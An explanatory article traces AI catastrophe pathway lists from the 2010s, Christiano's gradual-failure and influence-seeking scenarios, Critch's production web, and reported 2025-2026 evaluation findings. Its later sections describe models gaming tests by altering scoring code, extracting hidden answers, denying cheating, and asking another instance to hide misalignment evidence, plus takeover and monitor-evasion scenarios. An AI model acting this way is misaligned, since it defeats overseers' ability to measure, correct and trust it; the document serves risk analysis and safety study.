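# How gradual and multi-agent failures became main categories of AI risk

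## The lists of routes to AI catastrophe drawn up in the 2010s

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have described many ways in which it could end badly for humanity. In the best-known scenario, a single system becomes far more capable than people, escapes its developers' control and seizes power. In a newer one, automated companies trade with one another, need people less and less, and form what the researcher Andrew Critch calls a production web, which no person or single AI system controls.

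### Basic terms

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This includes humanity permanently losing control over the future, even if everyone stays alive and comfortable. A *pathway list* is a list of distinct ways AI could lead to catastrophe.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one actor or system to dominate all the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term strictly in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), requiring that the AI be able to achieve "complete world domination". A world is *unipolar* if one actor or system is dominant, and *multipolar* if there are several and none is dominant.

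*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days, weeks or months, and a slow one lasts years. Authors in the 2010s usually called these "hard" and "soft" takeoffs. Speed and polarity are separate questions, but they affect each other. If takeoff is very fast, the first system may be too far ahead to catch before a second one arrives.

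An AI system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its operator wants. Such a system can still do harm, through incompetence or because its operator wants something terrible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives two reasons why intent alignment is hard to achieve: people struggle to specify exactly what they want, and a system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running.

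### Why make a list

In the standard takeover story, a research group builds a system with general intelligence, the system becomes superintelligent, it escapes, and it takes over the world. Any of these steps could fail. Kaj Sotala, who wrote for the Foundational Research Institute, conceded in the summary of his own book chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), that critics who complain of "burdensome details" are correct. He also thought that attention to one scenario makes people miss others. So he looked for paths of the form "A or B or C", any one of which would be bad enough.

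The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the logic. In a conjunctive model the disaster D needs every condition:

D = C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ

D is then at most as probable as the least probable condition. In a disjunctive model any condition is enough:

D = C₁ or C₂ or … or Cₙ

D is now at least as probable as the most probable condition. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, with six conditions that must all hold, as its conjunctive example. Its disjunctive example is Nate Soares's 2022 essay "AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Both forms are simplifications, because a real disaster might need either C₁ and C₂ together or C₃ alone.

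Soares's title summarizes the disjunctive argument that catastrophe is likely because many separate routes lead to it and people would have to block them all. Sotala makes the weaker claim that several routes exist and one would suffice, which leaves open how probable any of them is. Several routes are grounds for calling catastrophe likely only if each is plausible and they do not all depend on the same doubtful assumption, so counting routes is not enough to estimate the risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of failure modes, includes the caveat that its routes need not be independent, mutually exclusive or equally likely.

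Other authors had more practical motives. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wanted to know how AI systems become dangerous so that people could handle them properly. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), he compared researchers who study malevolent AI to doctors who study how diseases arise and spread. In their survey *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger worried about "orphaned" risks, which someone had raised but the field had then dropped, sometimes because other risks were more fashionable.

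A list also lets people test a remedy against more than one danger. A post on the blog Windows on Theory, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), gives the example of access to the most advanced models. Some scenarios are a reason to restrict access to governments and trusted parties, but the danger of concentrated power is a reason to spread it widely.

### Two grids

The four lists below came from a small circle of researchers. Yampolskiy thanked Seth Baum, Tony Barrett and Alexey Turchin for comments on his draft; Barrett and Baum thanked Yampolskiy and Sotala for comments on theirs; Turchin and Denkenberger thanked Yampolskiy and Baum. The researchers nevertheless built their lists in quite different ways.

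Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, believed his was the first systematic attempt. He asked when a system acquires its dangerous properties, before or after deployment, and from what cause. He divided external causes into deliberate acts ("on purpose"), side effects of poor design ("by mistake") and miscellaneous influences from the system's surroundings ("environment"). The internal cause, "independently", covers changes that the system makes to itself. Two stages and four causes give eight cells, here with one of his examples in each:

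| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A saboteur alters the code or the training data | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | People extract a complete AI from an extraterrestrial signal | A self-improving AI becomes independent and pursues goals of its own |
| After deployment | A hacker flips a sign, and a system for curing cancer tries to maximise cancer cases | A user issues a badly thought-out command | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly | A superhuman AI strips out the friendliness mechanisms its makers added |

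The cells overlap. Yampolskiy admits that dangerous properties can enter at both stages, and that the line between the stages is so blurred for a self-improving system that he prefers to ask whether the system has passed human level yet. The cells also differ in probability. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) describes the matrix as an attempt to cover every path, regardless of its likelihood or severity.

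Yampolskiy thought the film plot in which machines become self-aware and rebel was probably the least likely path to dangerous AI. He worried most about AI that someone makes malevolent on purpose. Such a person can build in every other kind of fault, and a sceptic cannot dismiss the danger as a side effect that good engineering may avoid.

Turchin and Denkenberger considered this matrix similar to their own but coarser. They sorted risks by how powerful the AI is and by whose agency is involved. They reasoned that power correlates with time, so it indicates how long people have to prepare. Agency indicates whether prevention should target scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI.

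Their scale of power has three levels. Narrow AI is good at particular tasks. Young AI is more capable than most humans but not yet superintelligent, already improves itself, and must fight for its survival. Mature AI has taken over the Earth and perhaps spread beyond it. The columns of the grid cover human agency, the AI's own agency, the relationship between an AI and its human makers, the interaction of many agents, and cases with no agent. Human agency has three columns: error, terror, and the "rational" gamble of people who accept a small chance of disaster for personal profit.

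Many cells of this grid are empty, and the text follows the scale of power more than the scale of agency. It has seven main headings:

1. Narrow AI and AI viruses, including attacks on infrastructure and failures of nuclear command.
2. Hard takeoff, when a young AI is in a hurry and may stage a catastrophe to get free or to stop its rivals.
3. Soft takeoff and wars between AIs.
4. A non-aligned singleton, that is, a single system that rules the world and does not share human values.
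5. Failures of benevolent AI, such as a system that measures happiness by counting smiles.
6. Late technical problems, such as a bug that halts a singleton on which everything depends.
7. Late philosophical problems, such as a system that decides its goals are arbitrary and stops.

Turchin and Denkenberger noticed that the usual contrast between hard and soft takeoff mixes duration with the number of competing projects, and they suspected that the number matters more. Their rough estimate supports this. If about 100 teams were evenly spread within two years of success, each would typically finish about seven days after the one before. That lead may be too short to secure a decisive advantage, in which case several fast takeoffs would overlap. The figure of 100 teams was a guess, but the example shows that a fast takeoff need not produce a unipolar world.

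Their definition of catastrophe is narrower than the one above, covering only human extinction or the end of civilisation and excluding other drastic damage to humanity's potential. They still identify several dozen scenarios, and conclude from these that no single solution can cover AI risk.

### A tree and a menu

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, used fault trees to show how the steps of a single route fit together, which a grid does not show. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that engineers use fault trees to find the causes of system-level failures, for instance in nuclear power plants. The analyst writes the unwanted outcome at the top and works downwards through whatever could cause it. Logic gates connect the layers. An event above an AND gate occurs only if every event directly below the gate occurs, whereas an OR gate requires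 only one.

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied this to one type of scenario, which Barrett and Baum had already set out in a version of April 2016. It has five steps:

1. Humans create a "seed AI", which can improve its own hardware or software repeatedly.
2. The seed AI does so, and takeoff begins.
3. Takeoff produces one or more superintelligences.
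4. These gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity.
5. They use it to cause a major global catastrophe.

The catastrophe is the top event. An AND gate directly below it joins two nodes, one for a superintelligence gaining a decisive strategic advantage and one for its actions being unsafe. The advantage requires that superintelligence through takeoff is possible, that someone creates a seed AI, and that containment fails. The actions are unsafe only if human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it.

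The top of the tree thus has six conditions, all of which must hold for the catastrophe to happen by this route.

The alternatives appear at lower levels. A seed AI could be a novel design, an emulation of a whole human brain, or something else. Limits on takeoff could fail in a hard or a soft takeoff, and in either case through more hardware, better hardware or better software. Barrett and Baum give the most detail on human attempts to make the AI's goals safe. They distinguish three kinds of attempt, each of which can fail in five ways (nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the implementation is wrong, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong) and in two periods, before takeoff and during it, for a total of 30 nodes.

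In a second diagram of goal safety, they could not settle whether one good safety measure is enough or all are necessary, so they marked the gates "AND/OR?". They also put no probabilities on the tree, where each event either occurs or does not.

For their analysis, Barrett and Baum do not count the mere existence of a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage as a catastrophe. Humanity could therefore lose control of its destiny without the model's top event occurring. They call this assumption contestable and do not endorse it, but adopt it because much of the literature had in effect done so. This report counts a permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe in itself.

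Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (the chapter of 2018), works with something more like a menu. It has five headings, and a scenario takes an option from each:

- **The AI's level of strategic advantage.** This may be decisive or merely "major", which means enough to threaten a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths.
- **The capability at which it stops cooperating.** This can be very low or very high. An AI that expects a rival to move first may act early on poor odds, because waiting would make them worse.
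- **The source of its capability.** The options are individual takeoff, collective takeoff, a gradual shift in power, and "crucial capabilities" such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation.
- **How it becomes autonomous.** It may escape, its makers may release it, or it may stay confined and be in control anyway, as when a company no longer dares to ignore its advice.
- **The number of AIs.** One or several.

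Sotala departs from Bostrom mainly under the heading on sources of capability. An AI can be dangerous without surpassing people at everything, as long as it has the abilities that a takeover or a mass killing requires. Sotala points out that someone who controls a nuclear arsenal can start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

The familiar scenario combines five of these options: decisive advantage, high threshold, intelligence explosion, escape and one AI. Sotala calls another combination, of major advantage, low threshold, crucial capabilities, escape and several AIs, "the wars of the desperate AIs". In this scenario, many weak systems attack early, each for fear that another will get ahead, and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. The options can also occur in sequence. Sotala (2016) noted in an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, that an AI which had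 acquired power gradually might later find a way to suddenly become much stronger.

### Categories and entries

These lists are long, so it matters where an idea appears in them. An idea is a *top-level category* if it has its own first-level heading and definition, and an *entry* if it is an example or sub-item under another heading.

Turchin and Denkenberger's classification has a top-level category called "Risks during hard takeoff of recursively self-improving AI." In a section devoted to it, they define hard takeoff and explain why a young AI behaves differently from a mature one. "Market economy as a form of non-human superintelligence" is an entry two levels lower, under narrow AI and then under AI that affects society in dangerous ways. They give it three sentences and credit the idea to a 2016 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

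Later researchers mostly reused the headings. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) summarizes each of the two grids in a sentence that names its two dimensions and their values. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and review of AI risk classifications, used Yampolskiy's matrix as the starting framework for its taxonomy of causes, explaining that the matrix was highly cited, simple and comprehensive, and that Yampolskiy had defined each category well enough. Readers who know the old lists only through summaries like these will learn the axes but may never see the individual entries.

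## Easily measured goals and influence-seeking systems

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued in *What failure looks like* that AI failure would probably not resemble the standard takeover story, in which a single system overtakes everyone else. He described his alternative in two parts. In Part I, "going out with a whimper", people slowly lose the ability to steer society because AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure. In Part II, "going out with a bang", some AI systems act to increase their own influence and at some point stop behaving as people intended.

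Both parts assume that people have deployed AI across the economy and government despite failing to achieve intent alignment. Deployment on that scale takes time, so the story fits a slow takeoff best. In a fast takeoff, Christiano expected the same basic problems to arise inside an AI lab. He added that none of his concerns were new.

### Part I: proxies for what people want

Christiano's first example is an election. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can use trial and error, testing many ways of persuading him and keeping the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice can't rely on trial and error alone, because the answer depends on what kind of society would result, and no quick test reveals that. Trial and error is similarly better suited to reducing reported crime than to preventing crime, and to raising people's reported life satisfaction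 than to helping them live well.

Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Machine learning gives these goals a further advantage, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for the ones that score best. People will try to use this ability by choosing *proxies*, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about.

Take reported crime. Let C be the number of crimes in a city and H the number that never enter the records. The police then report

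R = C − H

crimes. R falls when C falls, and it falls by just as much when H rises. If a search scores strategies by R alone, it has no reason to prefer preventing a crime to hiding one. While prevention is the easier way to lower R, the proxy is useful. Once the easy prevention is used up, or the search is wide enough to include good ways of hiding crime, R can keep falling while the city gets no safer.

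This happens without AI. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, gives the example of CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that influences officers' pay and promotion. By Clarke's account, it made cities much safer at first but later led to widespread under-reporting. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. If the police had originally recorded every crime, these figures would mean that they were now recording only one in three. Clarke took the figures from a podcast, so they are better as an illustration than as evidence about New York.

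Christiano expects automated law enforcement to follow the same pattern to a much greater degree. At first it will reduce complaints and make people feel safer, but eventually it will do so by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. He also expects companies to go from serving customers to manipulating them. Investors who try to use their profits to change the world will have advisers who only convince them that they have succeeded.

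For a while people can repair the proxies. One reader of the post imagined a system that reduces reported crime by making the report form longer. Officials would soon notice and forbid this, and the system would have to find another method. But each repair only blocks a trick that people have understood. Christiano argues that as society becomes more complex, repair becomes too hard for human reasoning and needs trial and error. Trial and error needs a measurable goal, perhaps the number of tricks found or the inspectors' confidence in the figures, so the repairs come to depend on a proxy too. Eventually the systems oppose large reforms, because an honest count of crime would raise R, the reported crime they are trying to reduce.

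There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really get richer for a while, and educated observers can reasonably disagree about whether the situation is good. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

Some readers doubted that AI would make the problem so much worse, since companies and officials already chase measurable targets. One commenter argued that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano accepted that nothing about AI in general rules this out, but said his claim was about machine learning, which largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works. The forecast in Part I would therefore be wrong if researchers found a good way to train AI systems on goals that nobody can score quickly. It would also be wrong if, as another commenter expected,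 people used AI to improve their own reasoning enough to keep up.

The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the situation in Part I would last. He argued in the comments that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse most of the manipulation, and that if they have already lost the power to do that, they will go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano conceded that Part I might look brief to an onlooker, with an outright takeover following perhaps a year later. He had focused on it because he thought it was the last period when people could change the outcome.

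### Whether Part I would be permanent

Nobody need die in Part I, so it is an existential catastrophe only if people can't later recover control. Christiano said little about why they couldn't. Clarke proposed five mechanisms:

1. Competition punishes anyone who stops. A police chief who gives up a cheap but biased prediction algorithm may see reported crime rise, and suffer for it professionally.
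2. People who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them.
3. The harm is ambiguous. All the official measures look good, and critics have only a vague sense that life could be better.
4. Society comes to depend on the systems. If most doctors and lawyers are AIs, medical and law schools close, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again.
5. The systems resist correction, by deceiving people or by more active means.

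Clarke uses the first three to explain why people would delay and the last two to explain why the delay might become permanent. In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah also expected any permanent loss to come mainly from dependence and resistance.

Clarke looked for precedents. In climate change, the first three mechanisms delay a response, although the lasting damage comes from physical processes. Farming is a precedent for dependence. It arguably made people less healthy for thousands of years, but farming communities outnumbered and displaced foragers, and after some generations farmers could not have fed themselves by returning to foraging. Clarke and Shah both consider the colonisation of New Zealand the closest match. Each Māori tribe needed guns because other tribes had them, and trade with the British at first made the Māori better off. About 540 chiefs signed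 the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements and resorted to confiscation and war, and by 1872 they had substantial influence over the country's future.

New Zealand is evidence that a group can lose control gradually and through trades that benefit it at the time. It is weaker evidence that the loss in Part I would be permanent, because the British had aims of their own and fought for them. It is unclear whether systems trained to lower reported crime would do anything similar. Clarke thought the answer depended on how general the systems were. A narrow system with an end-of-day target might give better protection to people who don't complain, but it would not run a long campaign to change public opinion.

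Clarke and Shah also disagreed at first about how easily people could catch a corrupted proxy. Clarke had argued that the people who manipulated CompStat were caught because human institutions are fairly easy to understand, whereas machine-learning systems are not. Shah replied that researchers can inspect such systems more easily than human brains, so if AIs replaced people one by one, institutions would not necessarily become harder to understand. Clarke agreed, but added that one-for-one replacement might not be the most efficient design, and competition would then favour institutions that people understand less well.

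Christiano later called the catastrophic versions of Part I a subset of misaligned power-seeking, which he named as the main way the problem becomes permanent. Bad proxies could do a great deal of harm on their own, but he relies largely on the kind of system described in Part II to explain how that harm would become irreversible.

### Part II: selection for influence

Machine learning searches through many *policies*, or ways of choosing actions based on what a system observes, and keeps those that perform well on a training objective. Suppose some of these policies model the world well and tend to expand their own influence. They will perform well in training because that is a way to gain influence. Developers deploy systems that score well and trust them with more. Developers therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a policy seeks influence or simply does what people want.

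One reader thought this argument was circular, since training rewards performance and not influence. Someone replied with the example of a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could work out that scoring well now will help it get paperclips later, and so score well. Training would then select it without ever rewarding influence.

The usual argument for why AI would seek power is that a system with some goal works out that power would help achieve it. Christiano said he was more concerned that influence-seeking would first arise inside a system by chance and then be favored by selection.

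Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. He worried that they may be more common among all possible policies, because many different goals lead to influence-seeking while the intended goal is a narrow target. He found it reassuring that training changes successful policies gradually, so it might produce a policy that does roughly the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But as training continues, policies eventually become that sophisticated. If a policy still understands the goal imperfectly at that point, making it slightly more influence-seeking would raise its score as much as slightly improving its understanding.

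He concluded that influence-seeking was very plausible by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. These are judgements, and his argument better supports the claim that influence-seeking could appear than any claim about how often it would, because counting the goals that lead to it doesn't show how often gradual training would reach them. One commenter suggested that influence-seeking might need more computation than straightforward behaviour, in which case developers could discourage it by penalising computation.

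If influence-seeking did appear, people would try to suppress it with what Christiano calls "immune systems". They could, for instance, give more responsibility to systems that seem honest and helpful. But seeming honest and helpful would then be the best way to gain influence, so a careless test would make matters worse. Suppression works only if the checker understands more than the system it checks. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the checking has to be automated, and the automated checkers come from the same kind of training, with the same pressure towards influence-seeking. Christiano thought the same selection could also occur beyond a single computer, across an economy of interacting agents, as engineers tinker with automated companies and keep the ones that do well.

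### The correlated automation failure

At first, influence-seeking systems gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. They earn money for their owners and give sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Such failures might serve as warnings, but if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would justify an expensive response.

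Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Systems that used to gain the most influence by cooperating with people may then gain more by preparing for what comes after a collapse. Christiano expected the collapse to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail in response to the shock and make it worse, which pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained for, and those fail too. Frightened people add to the breakdown. The collapse may resemble an ordinary accident or conflict, except that powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably can't get rid of them.

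Part II is the only part of the story with a sudden event, because its systems reverse their behaviour when circumstances change. A system that minimises reported crime does so both before and after people lose control, and its effects accumulate. An influence-seeking system cooperates only as long as it benefits from doing so, and many such systems may stop at about the same time. But Part II does not require a collapse. Christiano also imagines military leaders issuing an order and finding that the automated forces ignore it.

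The two parts are hard to separate in practice. The reliance on AI in Part I gives influence-seeking systems the positions they later exploit. When a system fails badly, it may be unclear whether its proxy stopped tracking the intended goal or the system was never pursuing the proxy. In *Sam Clarke's Shortform*, Clarke considered a combination of the two parts more likely than either alone.

A commenter questioned the moment of reversal, arguing that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe and should therefore police one another. The commenter added that society might already be unable to survive every world leader launching a coup at once, but nobody expects this because the leaders have no way to coordinate it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written extensively on AI risk, replied that close coordination may be unnecessary, since many military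 commanders seized power at around the same time in China's warlord era. Dai also suggested that influence-seeking systems might act because they expect people to take their influence back. The commenter still found coordination hard to imagine among systems as powerful as today's companies, but fairly easy to imagine among systems as powerful as countries. The commenter ultimately doubted this route to a bad outcome more than the outcome itself.

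A later reader complained that the cascade was too vague to predict anything, and trusted the scenario less after rereading it. The post does not specify whether AI must control armies or basic infrastructure before a failure becomes irreversible, or how well the systems must cooperate to stop people from shutting them down one at a time. Christiano had written that any precise vision of catastrophe would be very unlikely, but the criticism is fair because without such details it is hard to know what evidence would count against the story.

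Shulman's main complaint was that the post sounded too gentle. The news site Vox had summarised it as a story in which people become irrelevant, and Shulman pointed out that AI systems in these scenarios end up controlling military force that people can't resist. Christiano agreed about Part II and said "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He disagreed about Part I, where he thought people could probably build systems that avoid killing anyone. Part II therefore ends in something close to the takeover in the older lists, but it comes about through many systems that people willingly deployed.

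Wei Dai objected that no single story, however broad, could cover most of the risk, and that a vivid one would stick in readers' minds as the only danger. He mentioned AI-powered propaganda that makes everyone effectively insane, and huge economies of scale in AI economies, where AIs can merge their goals and so avoid the difficulty of coordinating. Christiano replied that he had only tried to describe what happens if people fail at intent alignment. He said that some of Wei Dai's scenarios were separate problems and that others made the same failure worse.

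### The objection from economics

The economist Robin Hanson thought both parts conflicted with what economists know about delegation. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he treats AI as an *agent* that works for humanity, its *principal*. When the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the principal may get less of what it wanted, and the agent may earn *agency rents*, or gains beyond what it would otherwise take to hire it. Hanson expects these losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If people get twice as much from AI, they may lose twice as much to agency problems and still come out ahead.

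Hanson also knew of no finding that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Economic models usually already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are typically modest. His example was a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to run the kingdom and is not obviously worse off choosing abler ones.

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong answered that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it. Rents therefore stay modest only when institutions or rivals can catch and punish the agent, and Armstrong did not think people could count on this with powerful AI.

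Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his story needed enormous agency rents. He said it didn't, because ordinary rents are enough to make AI systems collectively richer. People may get richer too, just as a rising China makes Americans better off unless there is a conflict. But people's *share* of influence shrinks, and they may lose a later conflict with the now wealthy AI systems. The disaster would then come after the delegated work, from what the agents do with their gains, which economic models of delegation don't cover.

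Carlier and Davidson were also cautious because the models' results depend heavily on their assumptions, and because after a long search they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They were less persuaded by Armstrong's point about enforcing contracts. They argued that contracts should be enforceable while AIs are about as smart as people, or if other AIs do the enforcing, and that people would stop using systems they couldn't hold to an agreement.

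Hanson's objection therefore does not refute Christiano, but it leaves open how much rent AI agents would earn. Agents that earn almost no rents have little with which to build up influence. Competition could keep rents low, since AI is easy to copy and a principal could choose the cheapest of many identical agents. Rents rise when work is complex and hard to monitor. *Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) describes such monitoring problems in agents built on language models, which reason with parameters that the principal can't inspect and acquire information that the principal doesn't have.

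### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, found it in models from several developers. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models working on programming and AI research tasks tried to raise their scores by altering the tests or the scoring code, and often succeeded. METR found that the models showed awareness of going against users' intentions, and disavowed cheating when asked about it.

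Reward hacking persisted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in September 2026, describes agents that write the expected answers directly into their programs, reason explicitly about fooling the grader, and sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat. It cites the researcher Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit written rationale, which often presents the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

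In June 2026 cheating disrupted one of the field's main measures of progress. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

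| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; far outside the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR considered none of the estimates robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

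These results support the first step of Part I. The models pursued the score at the expense of the task, even when they could tell what the task was for. The results also show, on a small scale, why a measure can be hard to repair, since discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. They do not show that repair eventually becomes impossible. METR still caught enough cheating to know that its measure had failed, and the amount of cheating may depend partly on the wording of the instructions, which people can change.

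These cases of cheating are much weaker evidence for Part II. A system that pursues only a high score on its current task would cheat in the same way, even if it had no tendency to seek influence that outlasts the task. A capable influence-seeking system might well cheat less, because Christiano expects such systems to look as harmless as possible at first. Whether systems cheat openly therefore reveals little about how common influence-seeking is.

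METR took some reassurance from how overt the misbehaviour was. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also detect more worrying tendencies such as systematic power-seeking. METR credited OpenAI's monitoring of internal use and its decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training would pressure the model to hide its intentions. The inference is reasonable for clumsy systems but weaker for the ones in Part II, whose defining skill is passing inspection. METR acknowledged that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

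Evidence from outside test suites is mixed. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that routinely deceive or overstep their limits on hard tasks, but reports no known egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It predates the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust.

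These assessments depend on the companies' cooperation. The four companies could leave the pilot without public notice, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. According to METR, a conventional evaluation before release can't determine whether later models have improved or only become better at evading the monitoring. Determining this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

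## Automated companies that trade with one another

Christiano's 2019 story begins with individual AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. In March 2021 Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, focused instead on how systems interact. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, though no single person, company or machine causes it. He tells the main one, the production web, in four versions.

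### From management software to extinction

The first version starts with an algorithm that combines language processing and planning. Competing software companies use it to build "management assistants", which analyze a company's cash flow, workflows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly and even settle conflicts. The tools spread through nearly every industry and sometimes replace chief executives, and companies that automate less fall behind.

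The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and trade among them grows into a small economy. It includes firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities, and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together these companies, called the production web, can keep operating without input from anyone else. One of the companies then develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management assistant. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

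Each company now roughly maximises production in its own sector. Its real objective is encoded in a large network of parameters that was trained early in the boom and that nobody can read. Goods become plentiful and very cheap. Because human-run banks are too slow, the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace the transactions. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Nobody can win a case against the companies, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well.

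By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the companies' facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until people can't survive.

Critch then changes the details:

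| | Management first | Engineering first | Adapting banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First work to go | Management | Programming | Management |
| Later addition | Software that does engineering | Software that decides what to build next | Software that does engineering |
| Payments | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies | As in the first version | Some banks automate and keep the business |
| Governments | They audit the companies but learn little | As in the first version | They demand detailed reports, but countries with loose rules boom, and strict ones relax their rules or lose significance |
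| End | People can't survive | People can't survive | People can't survive |

In the version with adapting banks, some people ask their governments to shut the web down. The governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so they do nothing.

### The earlier statement in ARCHES

A year before the post, Critch and the machine-learning researcher David Krueger had set out the core of the story in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). The paper is more explicit than the post about why people lose influence over the companies. People can bargain with companies as long as the companies need human workers, customers or suppliers, but they lose all trade leverage once "autonomous corporations" can sustain and expand an economy without them.

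Critch and Krueger call an AI technology *prepotent* if it would transform the whole planet and humanity could not stop it after deployment. A self-sustaining machine economy could be prepotent as a whole even if no single corporation in it was. People might still be able to influence its effects a little, but the situation would be close to a permanent loss of control even if no one had died yet.

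Critch and Krueger get from there to extinction through what they call the human fragility argument. People need a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food, while machines can work under the ocean or on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore kill people, and an economy that people can't stop will probably make such changes through its waste or its use of resources. The exception is if its leading corporations coordinate to give people something like welfare payments and environmental protection, for reasons other than people's economic output. The argument is strongest for a machine economy with arbitrary effects and weaker for companies that people designed and that spent years supplying human customers. Critch and Krueger don't try to estimate how much efforts to protect people would reduce the risk.

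They are also concerned that nobody is responsible for making the economy as a whole safe, because each corporation has founders but nobody deploys the economy. They give the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a historical analogy for harmful interactions. It happened because competing traders were all using automated trading systems. The crash was far smaller than the event they fear, but it shows that programs working for different owners can together produce an outcome that none of the owners wanted.

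### Robust agent-agnostic processes

The versions of the production web differ in which agents act and when, but they end the same way. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process* (RAAP), one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. It is robust because it returns to its course after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because the agents can exchange roles.

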